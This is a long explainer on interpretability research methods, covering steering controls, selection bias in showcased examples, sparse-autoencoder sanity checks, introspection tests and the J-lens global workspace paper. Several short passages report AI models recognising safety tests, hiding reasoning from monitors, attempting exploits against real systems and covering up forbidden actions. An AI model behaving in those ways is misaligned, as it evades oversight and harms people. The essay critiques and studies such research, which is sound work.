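Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider these directions real features of a network's geometry. They also describe the result in the neuron block as a failure to find anything relevant, because the direction there changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% success for their method on another task. Makelov and colleagues had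 argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so three effects of that size together would reliably change it.

In the reply's strongest argument, Wu and colleagues apply the test in the table's middle row to unit C of the tiny network, although everyone agrees that C is the right answer. Pushes such as (0, −0.4, 0.8) leave the output unchanged, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing this part from C's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Intervening along what is left raises the output from 1 only to 1.8, so the test rejects the true explanation.

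That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define their interventions with directions of length one, and Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic doesn't support that claim. At length one the direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45) and the output reaches 5, so unit C passes. The misleading mixture of A and B also passes, because removing its useless part and rescaling gives the same direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one in this network, and Wu and colleagues are correct to distrust it there, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues note that the difference between the directions in the toy example is artificial. Their evidence from GPT-2 is better because replacing the whole block also failed there, so it doesn't rest on that test alone.

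The couplet experiment in Claude Opus 4.6 is uncomfortably similar to this. Pushing the activation along one direction changed the rhyme, but replacing the whole activation didn't. The tests differ because the replacement in the couplet experiment came from a written description that loses part of the original, whereas Makelov and colleagues used real activations from another sentence. Someone could repeat the couplet experiment with the activation from a couplet that actually ends in "mouse".

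### Controls for a disputed description

Besides trying a random change of the same size, researchers can apply the original change at other words to test whether its position matters. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed "rabbit" and promoted "green", and the ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. Replacing the whole activation with one the model produced on another input guards against causing the effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. The results should also hold with new wording and new examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines how much causal findings vary when researchers resample the data, paraphrase the prompts or change the comparison.

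None of these controls can show which of two descriptions of the same state is correct. For natural language autoencoders, Šekrst and Geld propose a first test that takes little effort. Researchers edit only the clause that says what the state does and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, and readers should treat it as unverified. If it does, researchers can use the difference to steer the model and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. They should also test the false clause about social class this way, since a true description ought to predict the model's behaviour better than a false one with similar wording.

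To decide between rival descriptions of a state, researchers need cases where the descriptions predict different things, as when Pfungst asked Hans for 13 and stayed bent until the 20th tap. Suppose a state is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might represent Texas or large cities in the southern United States, and testing it on a sentence about Atlanta would help to show which. For the state that seems to register safety tests, researchers would need prompts that sound artificial but come with good evidence of being real, such as a clumsy form letter from an actual customer, and natural-sounding prompts that say plainly that they are tests. The state should be stronger on the openly declared tests if it represents a belief about being tested, and stronger on the form letter if it represents artificial wording. Researchers would also have to steer the state in both situations, because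 a state can distinguish them perfectly and still have no effect on what the model does.

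## Are the chosen examples typical of the model?

A well-controlled intervention can establish what happened in one case, but researchers usually choose which cases to publish. Suppose that a certain way of steering a model produces a striking reply in 2% of attempts. A researcher who makes 200 attempts will get at least one such reply with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

and should expect about four. She can then publish a completely genuine transcript of something the model almost never does.

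To judge how typical the transcript is, a reader needs to know how many attempts the researcher made. If she reports four successes in 200, the reader can estimate the rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. A single success is also informative if it came on the first attempt. It favours an effect that appears 90% of the time over one that appears 2% of the time by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45. But if she made 200 attempts and published the best, the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, because either effect would almost certainly have produced at least one success.

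Often the reader doesn't know the number. Someone who thinks one attempt and 200 attempts equally likely should use

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 1.9

Even a reader who is 90% sure that the researcher made only one attempt gets a likelihood ratio of about 8, so a fairly mild suspicion of selection removes most of the example's value as evidence. Showing more examples doesn't help much, since 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate would produce about 20.

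### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues found the feature behind Golden Gate Claude among the 34 million features in their largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages, including Japanese and Russian. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

To steer with the feature, the researchers split the activation at every position into the part the autoencoder could rebuild and the remainder it couldn't. They set the bridge feature to ten times the highest strength they had seen in ordinary text, rebuilt the first part with that setting, and added the remainder back. If 3.6 were the apology feature's highest strength in the toy model, the same method would set it to 36 and turn the invoice activation, (1, 4, −0.5), into about (22.5, 4, 28.1). One feature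 obscures less of a real activation, which has thousands of numbers, but ten times the maximum is still far outside normal operation. When the researchers asked about the model's physical form, the ordinary model's reply was that it was an AI with no body, while the steered model's reply was that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

On 23 May 2024, Anthropic put the steered model on its website for 24 hours for anyone to use. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic noted that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it.

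The public release was better evidence than a page of transcripts, because members of the public chose the questions and could see that the model reliably brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. But Anthropic had chosen the feature and the steering strength. If only one feature in 100,000 had such a consistent effect, an autoencoder with 34 million features would still contain 340 of them. Visitors couldn't try a different feature or a random direction, and the demo was available for only a day. It also didn't test whether steering was useful, since a chatbot that brings up a bridge in every answer is a poor assistant.

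### Steering under test

Five months later, Anthropic published a test of how useful feature steering is. In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of 29 features of the same model that seemed related to social bias or political opinion, and compared the results with those of the unsteered model. They measured bias with a standard set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, and general ability with ordinary knowledge tests.

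The model's general ability mostly survived at steering strengths between −5 and 5 on their scale. Outside that range it deteriorated, sometimes until the model was unusable. A feature's label was only a rough guide to what the feature would do. Strengthening one that was active on discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by about 10%, but it raised the age-bias score by about 13%. Steering with a neutrality feature lowered bias on nine social dimensions, with a modest loss of ability. Steering could have looked like a ready-made remedy for bias in a demonstration of the neutrality feature alone, or useless in a demonstration of the gender feature alone.

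That evaluation left open whether a simpler method would have done as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AxBench*, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model. They tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 1 and 2 points would get 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge to someone who wanted a soup recipe would score zero.

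The researchers picked the best steering strength on some of the requests and scored it on others, which kept a lucky setting from inflating the result. These are the averages over both models and two layers in each:

| Method | Steering score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained method the researchers introduced | 0.543 |
| Pushing along the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
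| Strengthening a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Sparse autoencoders also did badly at detecting concepts. When one text contained a concept and another did not, the autoencoder feature scored the first higher about 70% of the time, compared with 94% for the simple difference in averages.

A plain request beat every kind of steering, but this result is less damaging than it first appears because some uses of steering have no equivalent request. For example, nobody can reliably make a model stop suspecting that it is being tested by asking it to. The result for sparse autoencoders is harder to dismiss, although Wu and colleagues compared them with their own method and used only fairly small models.

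SAEs steered poorly partly because of which features were chosen. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make it appear in the output. Steering scores rose two- to threefold when they discarded features with little influence on the output. The same gain would raise the average in the table to roughly 0.33 to 0.50, close to ReFT-r1 but still well below prompting. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues made modest progress on the same problem with their lookalike features.

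Steering can also work very well on a fixed test. In November 2025, Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced much of the drop to features for harm and refusal that together shifted the model's attention away from the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

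With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether the model had lost the right answers or was holding them back. The recovery suggests that the information was still there. Goel and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because it was simple to trigger and easy to measure, and they asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Still, readers know how many questions there were and how many the model got wrong, and nobody has those counts for Golden Gate Claude.

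### Pictures that survive a scrambled model

Some famous demonstrations of model internals looked convincing for years before anyone tried them on a model that had learned nothing. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards. If a map explains the classifier's decision, it should degrade as the weights are replaced. Maps from some methods did, but those from others, such as guided backpropagation, still showed the outline of the bird or dog in the image almost as clearly as before.

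Those outlines looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness and has no information about birds. Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which left no real relation between picture and label to learn, and again some of the maps hardly changed. People had found the maps persuasive because they highlighted what a person would look at, but a map can do that by copying the shapes in the photograph.

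Choosing a feature's most striking texts can also mislead because the results depend on which collection of texts is searched. Researchers who label a neuron or feature may read only its top ten texts out of 10,000, or 0.1%. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the top sentences from several collections for neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one collection but a different, equally obvious theme in another. Similarly, the apology feature's top ten texts might all be apologies in a collection of customer service emails, but be about bad test results in a collection of hospital letters. A label based on either collection could fit those ten texts without describing how the feature behaves on text in general.

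Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of the models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions scored similarly for the trained and random networks.

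Features from a random network can score well because the network still turns the word "sorry" into different numbers from the word "invoice". An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "sorry", and the description "active on the word sorry" predicts very accurately when that feature is active. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how varied the words behind each feature were. In later layers, the trained networks had more features that responded to a range of words, as a feature for a general idea would. So the autoencoders were picking up something the models had learned, but the usual score for readable features didn't capture it.

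*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), is more worrying for the method. They left the model intact and weakened the autoencoder, for instance by fixing its feature directions at random values. The weakened versions scored 0.87 for readability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. On an artificial data set whose true features were known, autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The 65% of variance that Templeton and colleagues explained in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore supports their features much less than it seemed to in 2024. Golden Gate Claude still shows that the bridge feature affected the output, but a convincing-looking feature is no longer a reason to think that the autoencoder has found the model's own parts.

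### A success rate beside the examples

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude could notice a change to its internal state. He found the activation pattern for a concept by recording the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned the concept and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything. In the best-known example, he injected the difference between the model's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text. The model replied that it seemed to detect a thought about loudness or shouting.

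A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming it and then named the right concept. This rules out a simple explanation in the style of Golden Gate Claude, in which the injection makes the model write about shouting and the model then infers from its own words that something is wrong. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

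Lindsey reported the 20% success rate alongside the striking transcripts, so readers who found the shouting example uncanny could also see that the model usually failed. The false alarm rate matters as much as the success rate. The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of that would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower than 3% and certainly far below 20%. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check that an injection didn't just make the model say yes.

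The 20% is the best of several results, though. If ten settings each had a true success rate of 15% and were tested 50 times, the best of them would average about 23% by luck alone. Lindsey published the results for the other layers too, and success was highest about two-thirds of the way through the model, a pattern that luck wouldn't usually produce. Still, 20% is best treated as a rate under favourable conditions. It's also weak evidence about what models notice in ordinary use, because an experimenter had planted the thought and warned the model about it.

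Even a low success rate can refute a claim that something never happens. If the controls are good, ten successes in 50 trials show that some process in the model can connect an altered state with a report about it. But missing four out of five cases would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to use such reports to catch a misbehaving model.

### Researchers who changed direction

Interpretability researchers had warned about the limits of sparse autoencoders well before they began to abandon them. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's version typically made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. He thought many outsiders didn't realise this, partly because papers reported the damage as a rise in loss (the model's prediction error) on a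 linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is much worse because reducing loss takes more computing power the lower it already is.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on the method and released hundreds of autoencoders for others to use. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. Their baseline was a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples and about the simplest detector that can be built from activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar tricks.

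No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new tricks. Someone looking through the features might well have found one labelled "harmful request" with impressive examples, but that feature would still have missed many harmful requests. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, though it acknowledged that the features had helped in exploring data sets.

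In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other members of the team, described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would pick problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on test tasks. Nanda, who leads the team, opened his talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests of its behaviour, which had influenced him. A method can do well on a test task and still fail at the problem the task is meant to represent, but test tasks at least make it possible for a simple baseline to do better than the method.

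Anthropic's change of December 2026 has more to do with urgency. Lindsey cites unwanted behaviour that somebody now has to investigate, including exploits against real people's systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are reasons to want quick results, but they don't show that taking models apart had failed. DeepMind's probe experiment is the stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders because it compared them with an alternative on the same task.

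Investigators don't choose the incident they study, and it needn't be typical because they want to know what happened in that one run. But they can still select among explanations by looking through thousands of active features until some fit a story.

### The cat and the car

The example that most influenced how researchers thought about neurons is a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Teachers used it to show that a neuron can respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* tells beginners that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron isn't responding to a feature that cats and cars share.

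*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation of it. If superposition is the right explanation, the combinations of features in a neuron are more or less arbitrary, so studying neurons directly is hopeless and researchers first need something like a sparse autoencoder. A great deal of work therefore depended on how people interpreted a few odd neurons.

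In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have been misread. He now thinks the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape they share. He suggests that a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then adds others that are related to it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron would call the combination arbitrary, because they wouldn't have seen how it developed during training.

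Cammarata's retrained networks are more important than his new account of the cat and the car, which is still one chosen example. When he and Olah first studied Inception v1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and now judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He reports that networks across a 300-fold range of sizes are also interpretable. The smaller ones have neurons for broader categories, such as cars of every kind, and do not mix unrelated things. This result tests superposition, which predicts that smaller networks should mix more.

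Cammarata's figures for language models are less secure. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He now treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate cases, and estimates that roughly 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The models, tools and criteria all changed between the two figures, so the difference doesn't show that understanding has improved. Cammarata also warns that his estimate depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

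Allowing for offshoots makes this especially unreliable, because a clever person can find a connection between most pairs of topics. A suitable control would be to mix the texts from two random neurons and ask the same judges whether the result looks like one job with related offshoots. If they often said yes, the 90% figure would mean little.

The essay drew enthusiasm and some sharp criticism, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the AxBench researchers, called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public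 an unrealistic idea of the field.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because describing when each neuron is active doesn't explain how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Money is also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

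In November Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge used it to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description is often enough to tell the two apart. The result is also a poor guide to how well the judge would detect rare firings. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 51, and only one of those would be right.

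Tigges and colleagues also ran tougher tests. Using their descriptions, one model simulated a neuron well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from silencing it, and another wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. Their descriptions also work best for the strongest firings, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neat theme can mislead. They argue that the weaker firings matter little, since silencing them raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

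Bushnaq's complaint about linear scales applies to that 2.9%. If a model's loss is 2.0, and about 1.7 of that is randomness in language that no model could predict, then a 2.9% rise is 0.058, or nearly a fifth of the 0.3 that training could still remove. According to the scaling laws that DeepMind published in 2022, training the model with a third of the computing power would raise its loss by roughly the same amount. That is not negligible, though it is much less than the damage Bushnaq described for autoencoders.

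The study of 23 open models by inneratom-ai also raised doubts about how selective the neurons are. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues used, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. In two other such models, neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple statistical method grouped the tokens instead. The study didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

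Linsefors (2026) is sceptical of superposition in neurons for a different reason. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, she argues that packing extra concepts into the neurons would cause too much interference between the concepts. She does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need a way to separate concepts in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues found the bridge.

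## Do invited experts and outside replication make a demonstration reliable?

In July 2026 Anthropic proposed another way to find concepts in the residual stream, and reported that a small group of these concepts has a special role in Claude's reasoning. Its researchers compared this group with a theory of human consciousness, so readers had good reason to want a second opinion. Anthropic sent drafts to outside experts, ran some of the experiments they suggested, published three commentaries with the paper and released its code. Boyle similarly named his witnesses when he expected people to doubt an experiment.

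*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people can put some of their mental activity into words, such as a plan for dinner, but not most of it, such as the adjustments that keep them upright. The researchers looked for states inside Claude that the model could put into words if the occasion arose.

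### The Jacobian lens

A language model's last step is to score every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with high scores are the likely next words. Changing an activation in a middle layer changes these scores for the current word and later ones. Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 0.01 raises a later score for "spider" by 0.03, a slope of 3. In a different text, the slope for the same number might be only 1, because the model uses it differently there. The average, 2, is a better guide to how the number affects the model's general tendency to say "spider".

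Gurnee and colleagues calculated such slopes for every number in the activation, using 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J = average of (change in the final layer at word t′) ÷ (change in the middle layer at word t), where t′ is the same word as t or a later one

Mathematicians call a table of slopes like this a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns final-layer states into scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, the researchers measure how far it extends in each direction and list the tokens with the highest values. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle-layer list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

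An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer, and in the earlier layers it mostly produces fragments of words. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps that lead to it. The researchers compared both with the J-lens on six sets of prompts where they knew which unstated step the model needed, and the J-lens did best on all six.

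The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a large enough mixture of these directions could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the states that can be produced by mixing only a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative amounts. They chose 25 because, at a typical word in the middle layers, adding more directions improved the match no more than adding random ones. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance.

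The 25 directions don't correspond to 25 separate ideas, though. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few words, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category through the many words that belong to it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at "a few dozen concepts", which fits the number of directions but not the results from these lists.

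### Swapping Spanish for French

To test whether these states affect the model's answers, the researchers swap one concept for another. Suppose the direction for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "French" is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (4, 0.5, 3). Swapping the amounts of the two directions gives (0.5, 4, 3) and leaves the third number unchanged. Real directions overlap, so the researchers first have to calculate how much of each one the activation contains.

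The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages that never named their language, and made a swap like this while the model processed a question about the passage. In the Spanish example, the model then identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when the task was to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. Across the eight passages, the answers to direct questions matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed.

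The continuation is a control, because a swap that merely damaged the model or made French words more likely should have affected it too. "Spanish" also appeared in the readouts about equally often in all tasks, so finding a word there doesn't show that the model is using it.

Eight passages is a small sample, so even if the swap worked on all of them, the true success rate could be as low as 69% (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The swap also changed only the activations on the question, not those on the Spanish passage, and a continuation may depend on the passage's activations more than an answer does. A second experiment largely addresses this objection because its swap covered every word of a text. The researchers replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties. The length the model reported rose from 46 to 65, but the model still broke the line in the same place when it continued the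 text.

They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They asked the model to silently choose an item, such as a sport, and split its representation of the item into the J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. This is the paper's best evidence that the J-lens provides more than a convenient set of labels.

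The results for reasoning are good but less uniform. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's summary illustrates another result with a swap of France for China, which correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, but it doesn't include the success rate for such swaps. In the paper, they worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words.

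### The experts Anthropic invited

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from seven people. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace where all those systems can use it. Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, wrote with Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also posted his response separately as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* and explained that Anthropic had asked for it.

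Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, the project's supervisor, in late May and early June 2026, while the paper was still changing. They italicized their later additions, so readers can see some of what their questions led to.

In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown "ignition" in Claude. In the brain, ignition means that a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to produce a large, lasting response or to fade. They proposed giving the model ambiguous input to see whether it settled on one interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues then ran a test with 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, replacing the name of a country in a sentence with a numerical blend of two countries. If the blend was 60% one country and 40% the other, the early layers stayed near that proportion. From about 38% of the way through the model, the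 activation moved almost entirely to one country.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was a lot, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The word lists later lowered the figure of 25. Another of their suggestions led to a test with a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model name France by mistake about five times as often.

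This improves on a rehearsed demonstration because outsiders proposed tests whose results the laboratory didn't know. However, Anthropic's staff still ran every experiment on Claude and decided which suggestions to take up. Dehaene and Naccache also recommended a test that doctors use on unresponsive patients to measure whether the brain notices a pattern across a whole sequence of sounds, but they report no result for it.

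The ignition experiment also supports the theory less than it might appear to. The sudden switch happened in the whole activation, and only somewhat sooner in the J-space. A network trained only on whole words might settle on one of two words whether or not it has a workspace.

### What the commentators concluded

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and think Claude has many of the ingredients of conscious processing. They also list important differences. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, while information in Claude passes through the layers once for each token. Claude has no body, and nothing it learns in one conversation changes its long-term connections. They remain cautious about how far Claude can be compared with people, but they have an interest in the success of their own theory. Dehaene acknowledges using Claude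 Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft.

Butlin and colleagues divide the paper's conclusion into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that Claude has some privileged representations that it can report and reason with, and they find the evidence for this strong. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what happens afterwards. They see encouraging signs of this but aren't convinced, partly because nobody has explained how anything gets into the J-space. The third is that Claude has the workspace the theory describes, connecting separate specialised modules. The paper provides no evidence of such modules, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

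They also notice a possible circularity. The case for a workspace rests partly on the finding that J-lens directions affect an unusually large number of the network's components. But the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later words, and directions with large effects will probably affect many components, even if each direction does so in its own way. A fairer comparison would use equally influential directions with no particular link to a word.

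On consciousness, they distinguish subjective experience from access, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. They regard the paper as evidence of access. They remain very uncertain about experience, though they think the paper should modestly raise people's estimates of how likely it is. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question about experience to disappear once science has explained access.

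Anthropic chose all these commentators, and none of them defends a rival theory of consciousness. The paper thanks 23 outside readers, including Michael Graziano, who proposed one such theory, but only seven of them contributed to the published commentary. The commentary doesn't show what the other 16 objected to, or whether Anthropic dealt with their objections.

Still, the selected experts didn't all praise the work. The philosophers rejected the strongest reading of the title, and Nanda leads a team at a competing company that had publicly turned away from sparse autoencoders, one of Anthropic's main methods. A more important limit is that six of the seven report no experiments of their own. They were virtual witnesses, although they had expertise, early drafts and, in some cases, answers from the researchers.

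### Nanda's four claims and the Qwen replication

Nanda separated the paper into four claims. The scientific claim is that the model has a "cognitive space" where it stores some intermediate steps of a calculation. He was persuaded, though he had already suspected this and so needed less evidence than a sceptic would. He also accepted the methodological claim, that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens does. The pragmatic claim is that the J-lens is useful, for example in investigating why a model misbehaved. Nanda was partly persuaded, but he expected many false positives and thought the method was better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. He took no strong position on the philosophical claim, that the space is like a global workspace. The J-lens could be useful even if this comparison is wrong.

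Nanda and two researchers he was supervising, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, worked from an advance draft to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used 25 texts instead of 1,000 and had to write new test questions to suit the model.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
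| Comparing J-lens directions between layers | Similar blocks of layers, less clearly separated |
| Unspoken steps in multilingual questions | Both reading and swapping worked |
| Texts with typing errors | Worked |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success after inspecting examples |
| Recalling a fact in several steps | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
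| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The Qwen result for multi-step recall is weak because it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. When a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, its directions for "France" and "Paris" may share a general association with France. Swapping France for another country could then insert part of the new answer directly, without a second step. In Claude, swapping the country took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests two separate steps. In Qwen, swapping the answer was just more effective than swapping the country. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris too closely related.

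Nanda nevertheless reports that his group replicated the core claims, which seems too generous. In assessing the original paper, he found the swaps in multi-step recall especially convincing, along with the planned rhymes, the arithmetic and a test in which the model had to repeat or change its previous choice. The first three results were weak or absent in Qwen, and he doesn't mention trying the fourth. The main exception is the multilingual questions, where swapping an unspoken step did change the answer. He also doesn't list the contrast between reporting a language and continuing in it among the experiments he repeated, although it is one of the results that most resemble a workspace. The replication does more to confirm that the J-lens can reveal some of what is in a model than to confirm that models reason with what it reveals.

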